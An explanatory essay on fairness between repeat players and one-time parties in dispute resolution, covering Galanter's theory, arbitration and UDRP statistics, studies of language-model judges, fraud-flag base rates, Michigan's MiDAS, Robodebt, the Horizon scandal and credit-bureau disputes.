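Even if a platform deleted the record label's name and letterhead before the model read the file, the label's complaint would still draw on thousands of earlier ones, while the guitar teacher would be writing her first reply. The American law professor Marc Galanter gave the classic explanation of why this difference in experience matters in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). His argument doesn't depend on bias, because he assumed that judges apply the rules in the same way to everyone.

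### Galanter's repeat players

Galanter divided parties into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and repeat players. An injured driver is a one-shotter and the driver's insurance company is a repeat player. The repeat player is usually larger and has less at stake in any single case.

A repeat player's advantages begin before the dispute. It knows from experience what will matter later, so it writes the standard contract and keeps the right records. The label will have dated proof of ownership on file, whereas the teacher probably kept no notes on why she needed twenty seconds of the song. The repeat player also spreads the cost of specialists over many cases, and it can accept a total loss in some of them if its strategy works best on average. A teacher who might lose her channel has to avoid that outcome, even if it means dropping a good defence.

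A repeat player can also settle cases likely to produce an unfavourable precedent and take the promising ones to judgment. Galanter cites Stewart Macaulay's research on American car manufacturers, which could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's lawsuit they could have settled for $10,000. The manufacturers wanted rulings that would guide later cases and the dealers mostly wanted money, so the manufacturers controlled which cases the courts decided. Repeat players can also lobby for more favourable rules, and they know which rules make a difference in practice.

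Only two of the advantages on Galanter's list, familiarity with officials and a reputation for fighting, depend on being recognised. As an example of the first, he quotes an observer of debt cases who noticed that a court clerk was more receptive to creditors he knew than to debtors he didn't. Hiding names would largely end this advantage. A reputation for fighting would remain, because the teacher still has to learn who is complaining and may give in when she finds out. Experience, scale and the choice of cases would also remain.

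### Win rates in arbitration

Large parties win more often. Galanter reports a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities, in which businesses and government bodies that sued won more often and lost less often than individuals who sued. But a win rate doesn't show whether the winner had an unfair advantage or a better case.

Private arbitration raises the same problem. Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) covers 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 21.4% of the cases that ended in an award. They won 31.6% against employers that appeared only once and 16.9% against repeat employers. When the same employer had the same arbitrator more than once, employees won 12.0%. This last figure is the most troubling, because an arbitrator may hope the employer will choose him again.

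Consumer cases gave a weaker result. Christopher Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz, in *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations* (2010), found that consumers won something in 53.3% of the claims they brought, and businesses in 83.6% of theirs. Consumers did about as well against repeat businesses (51.8%) as against others (55.3%). Using a different definition of a repeat business, the researchers found some evidence that repeat businesses had an advantage, which they thought might come from better screening of cases.

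Screening can greatly lower employees' win rate in arbitration. Suppose 100 employees bring claims against a company and half of the claims are valid. The company's lawyers recognise 40 of the 50 valid claims and settle them. A perfect arbitrator then decides the other 60 and finds for ten employees, or 17%, close to Colvin's figure for repeat employers. Bias plays no part in this example, but a low win rate in real cases wouldn't rule it out. To check for bias, researchers would have to examine the settled claims or give the same files to independent arbitrators.

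Selective settlement also affects any model trained on past awards. In this example, the training data would show the company winning 50 of 60 cases, although the company was in the wrong in half of the original disputes. The model might learn that employees' claims are usually bad. Hiding the company's name wouldn't help, because the file would still show which party was the employer.

### Domain-name disputes

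The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) has produced tens of thousands of published decisions in which one side is nearly always a trademark owner. Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to be bound by it. The trademark owner complains to one of several approved providers, which it chooses itself, and must establish three things:

1. The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
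2. The registrant has no right to or legitimate interest in the name.
3. The registrant registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

The registrant has 20 days to reply. One or three panelists then decide from the written submissions, and can cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant. If the complainant fails on any of the three points, the registrant keeps the name.

The largest provider is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. According to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026), WIPO handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024. Some of the 2025 cases fell under similar national policies. WIPO's figures show that 79% of cases in 2024 ended in a transfer, 1% in a cancellation, 4% in a denial, and 16% in a settlement or termination. Complainants therefore won about 95% of the cases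 that panels decided that year.

In 92% of the 42,306 decisions analysed in *The Cost of Silence* (Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, 2026), the registrant had not replied. The paper covers decisions in English on single domain names, in cases filed since July 2015.

| Registrant | Cases | Cases the registrant won |
|---|---|---|
| Replied through a lawyer | 970 | 53.1% |
| Replied without a lawyer | 2,220 | 26.4% |
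| Did not reply | 39,116 | 2.7% |

These differences overstate the value of replying, because registrants with a good defence have more reason to reply. Someone who registered a misspelt bank name to steal passwords has no defence to offer, while the owner of a valuable and lawful name has good reason to hire a lawyer. But some registrants who did not reply may have had a defence but lacked the time or money to present it, or may never have received the complaint.

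Adjibi and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts that panels cited, then grouped decisions that rested on similar facts. In 241 groups, every registrant who replied had won, while those who hadn't replied lost 1,359 cases. This evidence is limited because a group's 100% success rate may rest on a single case. The 241 groups belong to a larger set of 356 in which registrants who replied did better, and that set averages fewer than two contested cases per group. A reply can also change which facts the panel accepts, so two cases that look alike in the published reasons may have had different evidence behind them. Adjibi and colleagues say that their data do not establish what caused the difference in outcomes.

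In one large group of cases in their study, the registrant had obtained the name before the complainant first used its trademark. Encouragingly, these registrants won every case, whether or not they replied, because a clear fact that the panel could check was enough to protect them.

Defenders of the UDRP argue that trademark owners usually win because they mostly bring clear cases. WIPO-ICA (2025), a review led by WIPO and a trade association for domain-name investors, concluded that the system generally works well and needs no wholesale revision. It counted some 7,000 dismissals among almost 80,000 WIPO cases, including about 500 in which the panel reprimanded the complainant's side for abusing the process. The defence is plausible for most cases, but complainants choose the provider, and a provider that often ruled for registrants would risk losing business. Adjibi and colleagues cite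 research suggesting that such "forum shopping" affected about a third of past disputes. A company that sells automated decisions would face the same incentive if complainants chose the model.

### How language models decided the contested cases

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on WIPO disputes from 2021. It included only the 351 cases in which the registrant had replied. Complainants won 234 of these (66.7%). Language models condensed each case into agreed facts, points of disagreement, arguments and demands, leaving out the decision. The three models under test then had to name the stronger party.

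All three models leaned towards the complainant. When asked a direct question, Mistral was right 67% of the time and the other two 68%, hardly better than always choosing the complainant. Across the tests, Mistral typically chose the complainant in all but two cases. In the best setting, Llama identified only 31% of the cases that registrants had won. Its overall accuracy there was 72%, which implies that it chose the registrant in about 53 cases, although registrants had won 117.

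This lean may be bias, or the models may have learned that complainants usually win. A model that has read many UDRP decisions may have absorbed a success rate of around 95%. That rate is wrong for contested cases, for the same reason that a complainant's overall record is wrong for its disputed claims. Even the correct rate of 67% would produce a strong lean in a model that can't tell good cases from bad. Such a model is most accurate if it always chooses the complainant, which gets two-thirds of the cases right but makes every deserving registrant lose.

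Poor use of the evidence seems to explain part of the lean. When Pawar and colleagues told the models to rate each argument as strong or weak before choosing a winner, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 68% to 73% and Llama's from 68% to 72%, while Mistral's barely improved. Llama also correctly identified more of the cases that registrants won. The success rate in the sample had not changed, so GPT-4o-mini and Llama must have missed something in the arguments before.

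The models' lean toward complainants would be unfair to registrants even if it came entirely from learning how often complainants win. A complainant has to prove three things about the disputed domain name, and other trademark owners' wins don't help prove any of them. The prompts also called the parties "complainant" and "respondent", so removing company names would have left the cue that mattered. A useful follow-up would change only those labels and keep each side's facts and arguments the same. The models are small and dated, and stronger ones may do better.

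The same three models did better on 104 Indian car-insurance disputes, 66% of which the customer had won. Their combined vote, taken after they rated the arguments, was 80% accurate, so models do not inevitably favour the usual winner.

### What a better advocate is worth

A large company can afford better lawyers, and now perhaps a better model to write its arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a better model helps. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the judges had disagreed, so both sides had a respectable case. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, then decided the cases.

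Each advocate model appeared at random on either side, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would have let each win about half the time. The researchers defined persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of cases between them. A score of 0 means an even split, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time.

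The table shows five of the judges. Its first column covers the widest gap in skill, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. For the last column, each judge decided a case from the facts alone, then saw the same facts with an argument for only the other side.

| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate | Results that changed when the sides swapped order | Results that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
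| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano looks the hardest to sway in the first column only because it was so erratic. Swapping the order of the two sides changed most of its results. A buyer who chose a judge for its low persuadability might therefore get one that can't follow the arguments.

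Suppose a large company has the stronger advocate in 1,000 disputes as finely balanced as these, and deserves to win half. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, it would win about 720, or 220 more than it should, even if its name never appeared in the file. Most everyday disputes are less balanced, so the effect should be smaller. Some persuasion is also desirable, since judges should be open to argument. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges, so it's unknown whether people would have been swayed less.

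The last column is relevant to cases where the respondent doesn't reply. The three strongest judges in the table usually kept their original view after reading a one-sided argument, while DeepSeek-chat usually abandoned it. But all the judges had a neutral summary of the facts. In a real default, the complainant supplies most of the facts as well as the argument.

The stronger advocates seem to have won partly on legal substance. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case, it beat an otherwise identical advocate without them in all eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small and only one was statistically significant on its own. Style or structure probably mattered too. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed that GPT-5.1's were the best, but neither agreed with the judges that GPT-4o's were the worst.

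Judges also differed in whether they favored the side with more arguments. The advocate who made more separate arguments won about 57% to 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B was the judge, but only 43% to 45% when Gemini 3 Pro was. A company with thousands of cases could discover such a preference and write to suit it, which the guitar teacher could not do with only one case.

### Helping the less experienced party

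Galanter thought individuals could gain some of these advantages by organising. A musicians' association, for example, could collect its members' fair-use disputes and tell the next teacher which explanations had succeeded. *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, a later assessment, agrees that repeat players still come out ahead but says such reforms have arguably helped some one-shotters. The dispute system can also help directly, though nobody appears to have tested the remedies below on real disputes between companies and individuals.

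Limits on length are the easiest to impose. They stop a company from overwhelming its opponent with documents, and they reduce the effect of repeated claims on a model. They do little to offset differences in the quality of advocacy. The advocates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment all worked within 300 words, and the better ones still won. A tight limit may even favour a professional who knows what to leave out. Exhibits such as a licence should not count towards the limit.

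A structured form helps more, because it shows an inexperienced person what the decision depends on. In a domain name dispute, the form would have a section for each of the three requirements, and in the guitar lesson dispute, it would have one for each fair-use factor. Adjibi and colleagues suggest that the facts they extracted could serve as a checklist for panelists and a guide for registrants. A form can also make the model consider each point separately, which improved the performance of two of the three models in Pawar and colleagues' test. The form has to leave room for facts its designers didn't foresee.

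Questions do more, because they can bring out a fact that a party didn't know was important. Galanter described courts as passive, acting only when a party sets them in motion. A dispute system can ask the trademark owner when it first used the mark, and the registrant when and why she obtained the name. It can also look up the registration date itself, which protects a registrant who never replies. In the copyright case, it would question both the teacher and the label, for instance asking the label which market the clip harms. Each should see the other's answers and have a chance to respond.

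Help with drafting is the most powerful remedy and the easiest to misuse. In Suttle and Lillis's comparisons, the real arguments seemed to help GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1. GPT-4o with the arguments beat GPT-4o without them 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% for GPT-5.1. But when both sides received the arguments, the gap between strong and weak advocates shrank only slightly. A well-written response also still needs evidence. WIPO highlights a 2025 decision in which the panel warned that AI-written responses "are unlikely to inspire confidence" unless someone has thoroughly checked them. A drafting tool should therefore ask users for documents before it starts writing.

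One objection is that a judge who helps one party has taken a side. If the system suggests a defence that the teacher hadn't thought of, the label has to answer an argument its opponent would never have made. This help would also benefit dishonest people. In one of WIPO's 2025 cases, the registrant's use of a domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account, and a system that suggests defences might help someone like that sound legitimate.

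Part of the answer is to offer the same help to both sides. A form that explains fair use would do little for the label, whose lawyers already understand it, but would greatly help a lone songwriter complaining about a large broadcaster. The offer is still impartial, just as a court is impartial when it provides an interpreter to whoever needs one. Treating the parties identically also has unequal effects. Galanter quotes the legal sociologist Eugen Ehrlich's observation that applying the same legal rules to rich and poor increases the advantage of the rich.

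The objection holds against a system that invents a party's case or gives her argument extra weight because she is inexperienced. The platform should therefore keep the drafting tool separate from the model that decides, and that model should see only what each party chose to submit. Questions should ask for evidence that someone can check, such as a dated invoice or the lesson plan, and should not hint at the winning answer. If the teacher used the whole song merely to attract viewers, an honest answer about her purpose will hurt her case, and the label should win.

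## Fraud flags and the burden of proof

If the guitar teacher's bank suspects that a $2,000 payment into her account is fraudulent, the bank both makes the accusation and rules on it. It also keeps the transaction records and runs the software. An insurer that suspects a false claim is in the same position, and it saves money whenever it rejects a claim. A public agency may also have legal powers, such as the power to demand wage records from employers or collect a debt.

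There are practical reasons for combining these roles, since a bank knows a customer's usual pattern of payments and may have only seconds to stop a thief. But the customer can't check records that she can't see, and a fault in the bank's software can produce both the accusation and the evidence for it. The outcome then depends heavily on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before the decision-maker acts on it.

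### How often a fraud flag is right

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 benefit claims, 2% of which are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

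(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

Most flags are wrong because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching every fraudster would. If 30% of claims were fraudulent, 89% of the same software's flags would be right. At a 2% fraud rate, 90% of its flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 490 honest claimants.

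An overall accuracy figure hides the problem. The software classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The flag is still useful because flagged claims have a 27% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 2% for all claims, so investigators can look at them first.

### How sure to be before acting

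Whether 27% is enough depends on what the agency does next and what its mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *W* the cost of wrongly acting against an honest person, and *M* the cost of missing a fraud. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it does harm only if the person is honest. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

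If a wrong finding of fraud is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the probability of fraud should be at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, before an agency makes a finding. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil courts. When a flag means a 27% chance of fraud, an agency that needs 90% has to find more evidence, of a kind about 25 times as likely to turn up in a fraudulent case as in an honest one. Running the same software again wouldn't provide it, because the second run would repeat the first run's mistakes.

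The formula gives a fair answer only if it includes everyone's costs. Suppose a missed fraud costs an agency $500, while a wrong finding costs it $5 in staff time and costs the claimant $4,495 in lost benefits, penalties and debt. The threshold is 90% if both parties' losses count. If only the agency's losses count, the threshold is 5/505, or about 1%, and the agency would save money by treating every flag as proof, even if no one there dislikes claimants.

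The number the agency compares with the threshold also has to be a real probability. Fraud software often produces a score, and a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of fraud only if about nine in ten past cases with that score proved fraudulent. Some people would also refuse to trade a false accusation against a sum of money at any exchange rate. They can still use the formula to see what rate a given threshold implies.

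Official inquiries and audits have examined what happened when public bodies relied on software without these safeguards. Of the three systems described next, Michigan's applied rules to wage data, Australia's used a simple averaging formula, and Britain's was accounting software. None of them used a language model.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

MiDAS, the computer system of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, could decide by itself that someone had obtained benefits by fraud. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that the system was wrong in 93% of those it reviewed. That error rate is far higher than the imaginary detector's above. If 2% of claimants committed fraud and the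 software caught 90% of them, it would have to flag about a quarter of honest claimants to be wrong that often.

The 93% applies only to the cases the state reviewed at that stage, so it can't be multiplied by 53,633. A later review of 28,000 cases found a lower rate. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 staff had re-examined 14,454 of them, upholding 7,582 and overturning 6,872 (47.5%).

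In 72% of those reversals, the original error came from averaging a person's wages over a three-month quarter. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports wages of $5,200. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in each week that she truthfully reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

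A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The agency overturned an averaging case unless the employer supplied wages week by week, and employers often didn't. Some of these people may have been working while they claimed benefits. But the agency had accused them without evidence about the weeks in question, and it correctly lost on review when that evidence was missing.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Human review helps only if the reviewer looks for better evidence, because a reviewer who approves an averaged wage figure repeats the software's mistake.

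### Robodebt and the missing payslips

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme, which averaged income over a whole year to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual total can't establish. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed Department of Social Services data for the inquiry, told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about the flaw in 2017. The government kept using averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024),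 an overview from the Australian financial regulator APRA.

The same arithmetic harmed Michigan's claimants, but Robodebt shows more clearly what happens when the burden of proof shifts to the recipient. Once the system generated a debt, the recipient had to disprove it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that recipients often had to find bank statements and payslips several years old, even though the department had the power to demand them itself.

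Imagine a man who worked in a café for part of 2012 and received benefits for the rest of the year. In 2016 the department writes to tell him that he owes A$1,800. The café has closed, he threw away his payslips long ago, and nobody can now show what he earned in any particular fortnight. On the same evidence, he owes nothing if the department has to prove the debt, but the full amount if he has to disprove it.

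Lawyers sometimes defend putting the burden of proof on whoever can get at the evidence more easily. People generally know more about their own jobs than the government does, which is a good reason to ask the man what he remembers and whether he has any records, but not to treat his failure to find a payslip as proof of a debt. The same principle also counts against the department, which could have used its legal authority to request records from employers and banks. By leaving the search to recipients, the department shifted almost all the effort and expense onto them, so it had little reason to check a weak claim before sending it.

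Unlike the averaging formula, a language model could have read the man's explanation. But the models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to prefer government sources to individuals, so a model given both the department's figure and the man's recollection might well have chosen the figure. Its instructions would have to say that the department bears the burden of proof, that an average isn't evidence about a particular fortnight, and that the department loses if it has no other evidence.

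### Horizon and the presumption that a computer works

Horizon was the accounting software in British post offices. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the software, which turned out to be faulty. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, compares this with 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The yearly average rose more than sixfold. Better detection of theft could explain such a rise, but so could false shortfalls, so the rise was a reason to test Horizon rather than trust it. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

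Courts decided guilt in the Horizon cases, but a legal presumption gave the system's figures much of their force. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the presumption's history in England and Wales. From 1984, a party who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that rule. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the accused can show that it may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof returns to the party relying on its output.

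In principle, the accused can rebut the presumption. But a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence of a fault, such as error logs or reports from other branches, and the Post Office and its software supplier held that evidence. She knew only that her figures didn't match. The presumption is most dangerous when the accuser owns the device and decides what to disclose, and harmless when both sides can inspect it.

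According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government has argued that the Post Office cases were caused mainly by failures to disclose evidence rather than the presumption, and that changing the presumption would not fix those failures. This argument has some merit, since a prosecutor who hides error reports could also hide them under another rule. But if the Post Office had first had to show that Horizon was reliable, withholding the error reports would have made its case harder to prove instead of easier.

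Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence between January and April 2025. It proposed that reform cover software-generated output, naming both Horizon and automated fraud detection, and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Without that exclusion, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone worked before using any message on it. In 2026, GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quoted a minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

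On 10 March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and let courts demand proof of reliability when someone reasonably challenged the software. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that its sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it because she trusted the government to act through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's account of stricter practice abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a statutory authentication process. Arbuthnot observed that the criminal courts in these countries still function.

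The presumption stayed in force. Parallel Parliament's record shows that one speaker in the debate complained about "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026), which writes the procedural rules, had a smaller change than the amendment on its agenda for 1 May. The item concerned encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence.

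### When a credit bureau believes the lender

In a credit-report dispute, the individual makes the first formal complaint, but the claim at issue comes from an institution. A lender has told a credit bureau that someone owes money or paid late, and the bureau sells this information to other lenders, landlords and employers. When the person disputes it, the bureau has to decide between her and a company that supplies its data and may also buy its reports.

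At this point, section 611 of the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bureau to notify the lender and pass on all the relevant information the consumer provided, carry out a reasonable reinvestigation, and tell the consumer the result. The bureau must also remove or correct anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. The rule on unverifiable information settles the burden of proof, because it means the bureau should remove the entry if neither side can show whether the debt is hers.

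The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, found that Equifax had not worked this way. Its *Consent Order* (17 January 2025) describes a process that handled about 765,000 disputes a month. When Equifax sent a dispute to a lender, it reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes, sometimes with a little text, and attached any documents. The lender replied with a two-digit code to confirm, change or delete the entry. In "the vast majority" of disputes, Equifax accepted the reply without review, even when it held contradictory information. It also had no process for considering whether a particular lender was often wrong. The CFPB called this "excessive deference to furnishers", the lenders and other companies that supply the data.

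Consumers faced much stricter rules. Equifax accepted only certain kinds of document as proof, and generally required each to show the consumer's name, address and full account number. Depending on the source, it might also require the lender's letterhead. It did not publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their documents, and its staff never looked at most documents that consumers submitted online. Equifax could therefore reject a consumer's genuine letter for showing only part of an account number, even though a lender could win with two digits. If a person disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the new dispute was frivolous. It had no adequate way to check whether she was repeating herself because it had failed to fix the error.

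Equifax agreed to the order, including a $15 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The order's requirements for better procedures matter more than the penalty. The CFPB dates the failures from at least October 2017, and if Equifax received disputes at the same rate throughout, the penalty comes to about 23 cents per dispute, probably less than it costs to have someone read a letter.

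The CFPB sued another bureau, Experian, ten days before it issued the Equifax order. CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* summarises the allegation that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to the lender and followed the lender's response, despite evidence that the lender was unreliable. The CFPB also accuses Experian of putting deleted debts back on people's reports when a new company supplied them. Experian denies the allegations. The court refused to dismiss the case in October 2025, and the two sides were still gathering evidence after a further ruling in January 2026.

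Both cases continued after a change of government that ended many others. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB dropped six credit-reporting cases but continued this one. Kroll's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?* (2026) reports that, from January 2025 to the end of August 2026, the CFPB brought only one new enforcement action, which ended in a $1 penalty. Equifax had about a year to make many of its changes and must then comply for five more, so the order should bind it until about 2031. But the CFPB can end an order early, as it did in November 2025 with a separate order against TransUnion, the third large credit bureau (CFPB, 2025).

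ProPublica (2026) compared how often the three bureaus resolved complaints sent through the CFPB in the consumer's favour. Experian's rate fell from nearly 20% in 2024 to under 1% in 2025, and TransUnion's had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, the only one under the new order, showed no similar decline. This is consistent with the idea that supervision makes a bureau take disputes seriously, but the comparison covers only three companies, and the order doesn't specifically mention these complaints. TransUnion had also changed how it handled complaints from third parties, and a resolution in the consumer's favour is not always the right one.

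The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and come from credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including true ones. National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, counts 5 million people who complained to the CFPB about the three bureaus in 2025. A rule that deletes whatever a lender fails to verify in time gives a dishonest borrower a reason to keep disputing until a lender misses the deadline. But the same group cites a federal study that found verified errors in one in five consumers' reports and serious errors in one in 20. The CFPB and a congressional subcommittee also found that the bureaus' methods of spotting third-party complaints caught legitimate complaints.

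Checking costs money, and bureaus have spent little on it. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million items, according to ProPublica, although it has since hired more. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds through a full working year. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, told ProPublica that her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan had lowered her credit score by roughly 85 points. She sent the bureaus documents, including a letter from the loan's account manager saying she wasn't responsible. In response to a complaint, all three bureaus said they had verified that the debt was hers. When she later sent TransUnion the letter by certified mail, it replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026.

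With a language model, a bureau could compare the lender's answer with the documents in every dispute. The model would have to be allowed to reject the lender's answer and request the underlying contract. Otherwise it would only explain more fully a result that the two-digit code had already determined.

### What a temporary hold can justify

Banks and agencies object, with some justification, that strict standards of proof cost money. During the pandemic, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid $39 billion in benefits to 3.5 million people. State auditors estimated that at least $3.9 billion of it was improper, and Bridge Michigan reported that the state was unlikely to recover most of that. In April 2020, the agency's leaders had presented the governor's office with the choice of whether to pay quickly and risk overpayments, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA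 overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). The agency later acknowledged that for six weeks that spring, a sequencing error let some first payments go out before the fraud software had screened the claims.

Not all improper payments are fraudulent. Dale (2023), then the agency's director, wrote that the state had worked to waive more than half a billion dollars in repayments for people she considered innocent. Still, an agency that waited for 90% certainty before delaying any payment would lose a great deal of public money to thieves.

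Institutions also argue that disclosure teaches fraudsters how to avoid detection. If a bank reveals that it examines transfers above $3,000, thieves will send $2,900. This justifies keeping the detection rule secret, but not the facts of the accusation. An agency can tell a claimant that it believes she worked for a named employer in the first week of May without revealing how its software flagged her. That gives an honest claimant something she can answer without telling a fraudster anything new. If the agency can't support its accusation without the secret rule, it probably has no evidence beyond the flag itself.

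Delaying a payment requires less evidence than finding someone guilty of fraud, because a wrongful delay does much less harm than a wrongful finding. If missing a fraud is nine times as harmful as a short, wrongful delay, the threshold for a delay is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability of fraud. A flag that indicates a 27% probability is enough to justify a delay, but falls far short of the 90% required for a finding. The bank can stop the payment to the guitar teacher while it asks her what the money was for, but it can't conclude from the flag that she is a criminal.

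The longer a hold lasts, the more it costs honest claimants. Suppose each fraudulent payment among the 670 flagged claims would cost the agency $900, and each day's delay costs an honest claimant $20 in late fees and borrowing. Holding all the payments saves the agency 180 × $900, or $162,000, but costs the 490 honest claimants a total of $9,800 a day. After about 16 days, the hold has done more harm than good, even if it stops every fraudulent payment. The real limit is probably shorter, since a family that misses its rent can lose much more than $20 a day.

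Michigan's later record shows how a hold can turn into a penalty. After a state audit, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, because criminals heavily targeted pandemic benefits. But an honest claimant in that queue could go unpaid, just as if she had been found guilty, without the agency ever having to prove fraud.

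A deadline would prevent this. By then, the agency should have to show evidence beyond the original flag or release the money. It could still seek repayment if it later proved fraud. A bank has a better reason to wait when money is about to go to an unfamiliar foreign account, because the money may never be recovered. Even then, the bank can usually hold the suspicious transfer and leave the customer enough of her balance for rent and food.

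## Notice, reasons and appeal

Even a short hold is hard to challenge if the bank won't tell the guitar teacher what it suspects. Courts dealt with this problem long before anyone used software to decide disputes, and their principles for a fair hearing apply to most kinds of accusation.

### The principles of a fair hearing

A judge should hear both sides before deciding, because each may know something that the other doesn't know or won't mention. Suppose a luxury brand tells an online marketplace that a second-hand handbag is counterfeit. The brand has probably seen only the photographs, while the seller may have the original receipt.

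People should not judge their own cases. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction by a village mayor who received his costs only when he convicted the defendant, which in that case came to $12. The defendant didn't have to prove that the money had swayed the mayor, because the payment would have tempted an ordinary person. A record label that reviews disputes over its own Content ID claims faces a similar temptation.

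A judge should also give reasons, so that the losing side can see whether the judge considered its evidence and what it would have to contest on appeal. Reasons are a weaker safeguard when a language model writes them. Marioriyad and colleagues found that a model's explanation can leave out a label that changed its choice.

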